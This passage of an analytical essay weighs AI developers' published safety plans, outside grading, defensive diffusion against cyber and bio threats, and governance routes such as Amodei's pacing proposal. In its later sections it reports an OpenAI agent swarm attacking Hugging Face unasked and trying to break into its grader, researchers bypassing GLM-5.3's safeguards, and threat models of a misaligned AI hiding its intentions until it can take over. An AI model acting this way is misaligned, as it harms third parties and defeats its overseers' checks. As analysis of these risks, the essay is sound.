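Alongside the policy, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work. In April 2026 it reported that it had achieved two of them by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This work may make Claude safer, but it doesn't affect what other developers can build.

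Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety comes closer to a strategy. It describes three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, hard but possible, or practically impossible. In the last, Anthropic would see its role as gathering evidence and warning the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. This is a sensible answer for the worst scenario, but in the other two, a careless developer may still not use Anthropic's methods even though they work.

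### Bowman's checklist and the missing exit state

The most detailed account of how Anthropic's staff think about the later stages is a personal essay that Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the company, published in 2024. It describes what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to get done. Bowman had permission to share it and drew heavily on discussions with colleagues, but he stressed that nothing in it was a firm commitment and that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

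Bowman divides the work by what the best models can do. Most of the tasks fall in the first period, when models can't yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research. In this period the company has to stay near the frontier, align upcoming systems well enough to get useful work out of them, surround them with safeguards that would hold even if they tried to do harm, and prepare to pause if it can't make them safe.

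In the next period, models can replace people in those jobs and do much of the remaining safety research. Before the models become broadly superhuman, researchers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core of alignment, or something nearly as difficult, such as ensuring that an AI always accepts correction. Bowman lists no tasks for the superhuman period.

He left that part empty on purpose. He expects that by then governments and other important organisations will be so heavily involved that Anthropic will no longer have to make the biggest decisions alone. If it can still make them alone, he thinks its main aim should be to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, some of which may not exist yet.

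Bowman therefore clearly answers the first question by saying that the first very powerful systems are for safety research. He also thinks it very unlikely that the whole AI ecosystem, including other developers, will keep the worst dangers under control indefinitely, and he recommends helping governments strengthen defences outside the company, such as the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

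The quickest way for another developer to catch up is to steal the system. When models first become able to replace people, Bowman wants security that can stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers. One commenter argued that this is not enough once AI makes AI researchers more than five times as productive. At that point, the commenter said, a powerful state would very likely find a top-priority attack worthwhile, so the company would need to be able to withstand one. Bowman does ask for such protection, but only later in the same period.

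The commenter's other main complaint, which is close to MIRI's charge, is that Bowman should have given a clear exit plan and argued that its exit state (the situation in which the plan leaves the world) is acceptable. If he described that state, people could debate whether they wanted it and whether the earlier steps would plausibly lead there. The commenter added that a government facing this problem will probably ask the companies for advice, so it may end up using whatever plans their staff have written.

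As far as the commenter could tell, Bowman's exit state was to solve alignment perfectly and then hand over to the government. The danger was that everyone would then build vastly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The commenter wanted a delay first, of perhaps five years or more, and described a different exit state in which developers would build AIs able to outcompete top human experts, preferably by being faster and knowing more rather than by being smarter. People would need to trust these AIs at least as much as they trust well-regarded humans, even on important questions whose answers nobody can check.

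More than three years would then have to pass before anyone needed a substantially superhuman system to remain competitive. The trusted AIs would spend that time working out what to do next, which might mean research on superintelligence, a completely different kind of AI, or further delay. Much AI labour would also go into gaining more time by improving satellite tracking of data centres and ways to verify agreements.

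This is far more specific than an appeal to institutions, but it raised the same difficulty. Another reader asked how the world would stay stable when the second actor reached the same level. The commenter replied that the US government and its allies would have to stop everyone from building AI qualitatively smarter than people, and doubted that the laboratories could manage this alone. The commenter said that a private company acting without any government would have to commit massive crimes, and refused to recommend that. The other reader didn't think the US government was capable of such a plan, or would be within five years.

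So the exit state depends on a ban that a government might not impose, and like any ban, it would hold off the danger only as long as nobody evaded it.

Staff at the companies have since argued more openly about the first question. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the idea of planning to let AIs take charge, and sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He quotes a report, based on unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Jan Leike denies that there is a silent consensus for this.

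Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control. He thinks aligned AIs have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. That would deal with the next developer directly, since its system would always face stronger ones. But Barak thinks the current path leads to a loss of control, and according to Mowshowitz, the approach needs a cap on the rate of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set or implement. Mowshowitz thinks people shouldn't build superintelligent AI, so he isn't a neutral source on plans to build it, but here he seems to be reporting Barak's own doubts.

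### The answers side by side

In the table, "silent" means the document has no answer, and "outside its purpose" means the company wrote the document for a different purpose. Only the last row is staff opinion.

| Document | What the system is for | What stops the next developer | How long that must hold | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | "Stop competing with and start assisting" a trustworthy leader | Silent | Silent |
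| OpenAI, 2023 post | Abundance, growth and new science | AGI projects "slow down at critical junctures" | Long enough for society "to adapt" | Silent |
| Altman, 2026 principles | General AI for as many people as possible, including for defence | "A society-wide approach" and periods of collaboration | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI, November 2026 essay | To "maximize human empowerment" | Shared standards and safeguards at each threshold | No end date, since the limits "can evolve" | Silent |
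| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Outside its purpose | Security levels recommended to the industry | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Outside its purpose | Industry recommendations and commitments tied to competitors | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose |
| Bowman, personal essay | Safety research | Security, outside defences, then governments | Silent | Silent |

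The charge that the companies have no plan at all is false for OpenAI, which has published four documents that address other developers. Critics are right that the Charter and the 2023 post do not explain what an aligned system would do about those developers. That criticism is much weaker against the 2026 principles, where Altman names defensive uses. There, critics can mainly argue that his approach would fail, which nobody can settle by reading the documents.

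The charge is strongest in the last column. Over eight years and several changes of strategy, OpenAI has had time to describe how people would recognise that the danger was over, but none of the four documents contains a test for this. A company could use thresholds for continuing development to decide when to build its next model, but not to determine when the danger from other developers' models had passed.

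The companies' plans give only slightly more detail about duration. The few definite periods that a company has announced concern its own conduct. Business Standard reported that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The commenter on Bowman's essay wanted a period of years that would apply to everyone.

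Most of the charge does not apply to the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They are policies for testing and protecting the companies' own models, and such policies do not need to say how the acute risk period ends. A critic can still fairly object to the clauses about competitors, or reject a framework when somebody offers it as the company's plan for surviving superintelligence.

### How outside reviewers graded the companies

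The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, research, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each expert gave a letter grade for every area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the six areas, existential safety, has four indicators.

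| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry in the Future of Life Institute's report card, as it had been in the previous edition. In December 2025 the institute concluded that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). In 2026 the reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud defer entirely to government guidance on existential safety, which the institute describes as "complete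 passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI.

The panel was not a random sample of experts. It included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned publicly about existential risk, and Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven members disagreed. Some of the low grades may partly reflect secrecy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's November proposals or the latest version of Anthropic's policy.

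The bigger limitation for this charge is that the grades mix different problems. The institute lists four constructive attempts at existential safety: Anthropic's classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models, Meta's provisions against loss of control, and OpenAI's call for new governance institutions. Only OpenAI's has much to do with other developers. A company could earn a better grade by monitoring its own models more closely, without knowing what to do about another developer's models.

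## How gradually spreading defences are meant to reduce the danger

Altman's 2026 principles and Bowman's essay both address the risk from the next developer partly through defensive diffusion, which means spreading AI-built protections through society before attackers or careless developers have equal capabilities. Nobody has to stop other developers from building their systems, because those systems could do less damage.

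In cybersecurity, a careful developer might be the first to build a model that finds unknown flaws in software. The developer withholds the model from the public but gives early access to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids. They use it to find and fix flaws in their own products, and the fixes spread as people install updates. Some months later, a less careful developer releases an equally capable model to everybody. Criminals use it to search the same software, but most of the flaws it would have found have already been fixed.

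Defenders get a head start only if the developer has a lead. Even then, they may not have enough staff to deal with everything the model finds, and a repair protects nobody until people install it. When a stronger model arrives, the defenders have to start again.

### What a careful leader could do with its lead

The fullest account of what a careful leader could do is *Racing through a minefield* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. A developer on the verge of extremely powerful AI may cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits, somebody less careful may get there first. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield where one mine could endanger all the racers.

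He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together always have enough power to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe once it is running. He doesn't want cautious developers to drop out, because the incautious ones would then have the strongest systems.

Karnofsky suggests six kinds of work, and powerful AI could help with all of them. Developers can put more effort into alignment, and they can look for evidence of danger to show others, for example by deliberately training a small system to behave badly. They can make deals to avoid racing, perhaps letting each company's AI watch the others for signs of risk. They can share safety techniques widely while protecting the models themselves from theft. Governments can monitor the world for dangerous projects and stop them. Once developers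 have systems they trust, they can deploy them quickly as a defence.

He expects deployed systems to protect people in two ways. If many people use AI to find and repair security holes, an equally powerful hostile AI will have fewer to exploit. A misaligned AI would also find it harder to make money or gain allies if it had to compete with equally powerful safe ones. This second idea is close to Christiano's point about using up easy opportunities.

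Karnofsky thinks a developer should deploy when the risk of holding back is greater than the risk of going ahead. He admits that this is very hard to judge, and that developers will be biased towards thinking their own systems safer than others'. Even if making an AI safe took only about 10% more effort, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers could skip that extra work. If a dangerous launch seemed close, he would put much of his hope in governments finding and stopping the project. His essay therefore gives little support to the view that defences alone are enough. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity stays reckless.

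### Defence without a trusted leader

Karnofsky's approach depends on someone careful being in the lead. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants defences that work whoever is in the lead. In *d/acc*, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he proposes speeding up technologies that protect more than they harm, with a preference for those that don't give a central authority more power.

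His argument rests on the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to cause harm compared with preventing it at a given level of technology. He expects free and decentralised societies to do well when defence is easy, but when attack is easy he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays at the top permanently. Like Critch, he worries about the group that saves everybody, but he would rather change the technology than rely on institutions to restrain it.

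Early access for defenders fits d/acc badly. If a company lets only people it trusts use a dangerous model, it decides whose software gets repaired first, but Buterin wants tools that keep people safe even if the good guys, or the good AIs, are not in charge.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He accepted much of this. He suggested making the owners of computers and laboratories legally liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm, to give them a reason to secure it beforehand. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This measure belongs with the rules that slow followers down.

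Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why a head start always runs out. She was answering a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, locking up model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and adding safeguards. She points out that the cost of the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. To stop novices from using a model to attack a power grid, the authorities would have to watch more and more people every year.

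Toner would instead use the delay to prepare. She calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Many of the preparations don't need AI. Her examples include training the companies that run critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued generally for such work as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

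The buffer can be longer than the lead because it starts when people can clearly see a capability coming. If tests give six months' warning before the leader builds a dangerous model, and a follower builds one four months later, society has ten months to prepare. Toner therefore wants better forecasts, as well as short delays before developers release dangerous capabilities openly. She doesn't promise that this will work, and she is pessimistic if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

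### Whether protection arrives in time

Defensive diffusion works only if protection spreads faster than the lead runs out. Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses in every period of *h* months, which is the repair half-life. If the leader is *L* months ahead, then when the follower arrives

share of weaknesses still open = 2<sup>−*L*/*h*</sup>

If the half-life is two months and defenders have a four-month lead, they fix half of the weaknesses in the first two months and half of the rest in the next two, leaving a quarter still open. The table gives the result for other assumed values.

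| Repair half-life | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.4% open | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% | 71% |

Defenders can't start repairs on the first day, so the true figures would be worse. If arranging access and sorting through the findings takes a month, a four-month lead leaves three months for repairs. With a two-month half-life, 35% of the weaknesses would still be open at the end. Even with all four months for repairs, defenders would need a half-life of about 18 days to get down to 1%.

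It is hard to say how much safer people are when three quarters of the flaws are gone. A serious attack often has to combine several flaws. If it needs three particular ones, and each has a one in four chance of still being open, the attack has a 1 in 64 chance of working. But if an attacker can try 100 such combinations that share no flaws, the chance that at least one works is about 79% (1 − (63/64)<sup>100</sup>).

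A single half-life also doesn't show how long the slowest repairs take. If nine tenths of systems have a half-life of two weeks and the remaining tenth never get repaired, about 10% of all systems are still vulnerable after four months, nearly all of them in that last tenth. A longer lead would hardly help those systems, so somebody has to replace or disconnect them.

### How long the leads are

Most measurements of the lead concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch scored models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no model was significantly better. The lag was six months if the open-weight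 model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

The real gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though outside hosting services may make the open models look worse than they are. If the gap were eight months, the two-month half-life would leave 6% of weaknesses open instead of 25%.

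*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, uses the institute's own tests to put the lag at four to seven months for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders seem to be getting less time. The institute warns against applying these figures to anything but cyber skills.

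Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the level closed models had reached on Epoch's cyber index six to seven months earlier. But the lag depends on the test. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, succeeded in 56. On that comparison, the lag was about four months.

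These figures don't measure how far ahead a company is of its closest competitor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. If the next careless developer is another leading company, defenders may have only weeks. With a two-month half-life, about 85% of the weaknesses would still be open after two weeks.

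### Cybersecurity as the nearest trial

Defenders have already tried most of the sequence with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than six months after announcing the model, Anthropic said that the equally capable models it had been worried about "have now arrived".

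OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a public version that refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Restricting only advanced cyber use gives ordinary customers a useful model sooner than Anthropic's approach does, but defenders lose their head start if someone bypasses the refusals.

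Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities is an achievement, but people still have to fix them. If the defenders had found them all at once and fixed them at the rate given by the assumed half-life, about 2,500 would still have been open four months later.

GLM-5.3 then gave everybody similar abilities. Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product, which is a reason for some caution about this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the model too, including those Anthropic never invited.

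The results so far are mixed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Within weeks, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people were talking about "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and forced change in how people work with software. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

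Both sides can cite October's surge of disclosed vulnerabilities as evidence, since a large and successful search by defenders would produce one, and so would attackers getting ahead. Nobody can observe how the autumn would have gone without Glasswing. Lambert takes the strain on the emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, which is true only as long as the teams can keep up.

### When the repair shows attackers where to look

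Defenders can give attackers information by publishing a fix. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users, an interval known as the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, measured how well GLM-5.3 could use that interval. The model identified which published changes repaired security flaws and built attacks on the version people were still running. Someone could lose the files on their computer just by opening a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

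According to a Russian-language account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the open model GLM 5.3 broke into all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. Firefox was releasing roughly once a week, which is very fast by the standards of most software but was still too slow. A repair half-life of two months would be far too slow for flaws like these, and makes sense only for flaws that attackers haven't found yet.

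Defenders can reduce the danger by fixing vulnerabilities faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of the advice was new. Many organisations have presumably had reasons for not following it.

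Epoch's researchers spent about $100,000 trying to use AI to attack an up-to-date version of Chrome and failed. Anthropic's researchers got a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two publicly known Chrome flaws into an attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The experiments differ in too many ways to give an exact cost ratio, but the enormous gap suggests that up-to-date software can be far more expensive to attack than software with known flaws, which is good evidence for the central claim of defensive diffusion. Epoch still warns that a stronger model may succeed against Chrome.

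Stronger models have already taken control of a simulated network that looked well protected. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, which the institute took five months to build. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the typical run cost $168.

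The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders were watching the network, some of Windows' protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. The test therefore doesn't show that these models could get past a good security team. But the network followed most of the standard security advice, and Haigh thought it might be more secure than many real ones. Followers may have similar models within months. Defences that are strong enough against one follower may therefore be too weak against the next, and defenders need a new head start for every generation of models.

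### Why biology may take years

Software companies can send the same fix to millions of computers in a day, but biological defences are mostly physical things that people have to make, test, deliver and maintain. Toner's examples are stockpiles of masks, disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase vaccine production, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. She says she isn't an expert in the field.

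If such protections halve the remaining weakness every two years, as in the table's bottom row, a four-month lead leaves 89% of it in place and a full year leaves 71%. The two-year figure is an assumption, but no plausible lead would be long enough for a country to refit the ventilation in its buildings. Toner thought the buffer for one danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

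Buterin illustrates success with a scenario set in 2042. A new virus appears, and pocket testers detect it in the air after a software update. Instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities are weeks away. Most people rely on filtered air, and about 60% follow simple rules, such as putting on a mask when the tester beeps. The outbreak is over within two months. Almost all of this depends on equipment that people installed years earlier.

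Biological defences can stop an outbreak without protecting every building, because an outbreak dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect four people, filters that halve transmission and precautions that cut the remainder by 60% bring the number down to 0.8. A power company's unpatched software flaw, by contrast, is no less dangerous to it when other companies patch theirs. Clean air also protects against airborne viruses that nobody has designed yet, whereas most software repairs fix one flaw at a time.

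That is a strong reason to start on biological defences long before a dangerous model exists, rather than relying on the lead to build them. During the years in between, safety depends mainly on keeping dangerous help away from people who want to do harm, and Toner supports limited restrictions for that purpose.

### Patches against a superintelligence

MIRI objects that none of this would stop a misaligned superintelligence. Patches fix only known software flaws, and a superintelligence would look for others. It may not need software flaws at all if it can persuade an employee to let it in, or do its damage in a way people haven't considered. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to relying on weak AI systems.

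Toner more or less agrees. She limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience of new tools reaching bad actors but none of machines smarter than themselves. Much of the evidence from 2026 also concerns people using AI as a tool, so we can learn little from it about an AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

The best reply is that MIRI compares a future attacker with present-day defences. On Karnofsky's account, a misaligned system would appear in a world where safe systems of similar power were already guarding computers, watching for suspicious behaviour and helping governments find dangerous projects. It would have to beat all of those systems, and it couldn't count on human defenders being slow. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires the hostile system to be far ahead of the defenders' systems, not just much cleverer than people.

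Buterin adds that some defences don't depend on guessing the attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he responded to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, annihilates humanity by 2030. Bitcoinist reports that he sees formal verification, isolated programs and secure hardware as the basis of a defence that could stop an AI from hijacking systems. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, whatever input it receives. If the proof is correct, even a superhuman AI can't find an input that makes the program violate its specification. But an attacker can still exploit the hardware, a mistake in the specification, or the person with the password, because the proof doesn't cover them.

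The reply depends on the defenders' AIs being trustworthy, since people would be giving them access to the world's most important systems. Amodei himself doubts that similarly trained AIs would keep one another in check. The defenders also can't be much weaker than the attacker, because a difference of one generation can decide the outcome. In AISI's test, successive OpenAI models went from never defeating a hardened network to always defeating it.

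If a careful developer has the stronger system and it is aligned, the difference in strength favours the defenders, and MIRI's objection is much weaker. The earlier patches will probably give little protection if the strongest system in the world is misaligned, whoever built it. Spreading defences can therefore make a late and careless developer much less dangerous, but only if the careful developers stay ahead for as long as anyone is building stronger systems. Measurements from 2026 put their lead over freely available models at perhaps four to seven months, and their leads over each other at much less.

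## Whether governance can end the period or only buy time

Spreading defences works only while careful developers stay ahead, and no company can guarantee that its rivals will stay behind. Governments might be able to arrange this. A coalition of democracies could keep a lead in AI and bargain from strength, governments could help the leading developers slow down together, or states could impose and enforce a worldwide ban on the most dangerous work.

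Any of these could postpone the day on which somebody can destroy the world with AGI, but the acute risk period ends only if that day never comes. A delay is easy to mistake for an ending, because a treaty that nobody breaks for five years keeps people as safe during those years as a permanent solution would, even if it fails in the sixth.

### A coalition that bargains from strength

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed what he called an entente. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their rivals. Once ahead, they would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported them. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the competition than fighting a much stronger coalition.

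This strategy answers MIRI's question more directly than the companies' official documents do, because the next developer stops when its government takes the deal. But it also resembles a pivotal act carried out by states. Before the coalition can offer anyone the deal, it must quickly build a very dangerous system, one strong enough to make resistance pointless. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that, whatever one thinks of the geopolitics, the strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. If nobody knows how to control such a system, even the side that wins the race will lose control of it.

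By January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had dropped most of the bargain. He still wanted the United States and its allies to achieve "predominance" in powerful AI, so that they could contain autocracies and limit what those governments do with it. His five defences against AI-enabled autocracy begin with refusing to sell chips to China and include an international taboo on the worst abuses, but none is an offer that might persuade China to stop. He had also grown more worried about his own side. He warned that democracies could turn AI against their citizens and that AI companies were themselves a danger.

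Amodei also gave the lead a new purpose. Chip controls would slow autocracies down by a few years, and democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. If the controls put China three years behind and the coalition insists on finishing at least one year ahead, it can use up to two years to take more care. China would then build powerful AI a year after the coalition does, unless the coalition used its advantage to prevent that. Amodei wrote that the coalition would be in a position to contain autocracies, but he did not describe how it would do so.

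The coalition needs fewer governments to agree than any other political route, since only a handful of countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. These countries can check compliance through export licences and customs, though smugglers will get some chips through. The arrangement lasts until Chinese factories catch up, which Amodei expected to take several years. At that point the coalition has no treaty with China to rely on.

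China is also much closer to the United States in models than in chips. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, and argues that their main task now is to avoid squandering it. But the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was only about four to seven months behind the best American models at cyberattacks, and a lead that short provides little extra time.

The greatest risk comes just before the coalition succeeds. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with powerful AI, which might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. If Chinese leaders believe this, they would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack American data centres while they still can. The magazine Current Affairs finds his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and the plan does depend on the autocracies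 not attacking before the coalition succeeds.

### How Amodei came round to slowing down

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but eight months later he asked the whole industry to slow down. He had argued in January that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody could make them stop.

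Amodei changed his position in stages. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions react far too slowly for AI. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted governments to be able to block or reverse the deployment of a powerful model if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk. The assessors would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His international plans still consisted mainly of an alliance of democracies behind export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. This is the statement with about 1,300 signatures that Clark reported on.

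Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

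His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, permanently. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some such agreements difficult, so they need the government's help.
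3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted to slow training, not halt it. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use the time to work on alignment. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them for alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

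MIRI is much less hopeful about research on present models, because it doubts that researchers can learn from weak systems how one able to take over would behave. If MIRI is right, two years of studying present models will teach researchers a good deal about those models, but perhaps not enough about a system that could take over.

Even if Amodei is right, the plan is designed only to delay developers, who still reach the critical levels after the extra year or two, but with better alignment methods. Amodei (2026) gives some reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to expect this to be enough. Companies copy one another's published safety techniques, partly because job candidates ask for them, and well-built AI is among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. In his account, the period ends because alignment methods and defences spread, and pacing gives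 both time to do so. A developer that ignored the methods and was strong enough to beat the defences would still be a catastrophe.

### Who would have to slow down

Other company heads reacted warmly. Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorses the whole plan. Altman committed only to admitting evaluators, and Musk made no commitment.

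President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and called the fear of AI a hoax. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, read the essay as an attempt to curb China's development and keep it out of AI governance. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero collected these reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

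The American companies can't gain a year or two alone. If they all stopped advancing for twelve months, a follower four to seven months behind would catch up and end the year at least five months ahead. The follower's lead might be smaller than that, because followers partly copy the leaders. Some train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and would slow down once they had nothing new to imitate. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Even so, an extra year for everybody requires China to slow down, either by agreement or because it lacks the means to go faster.

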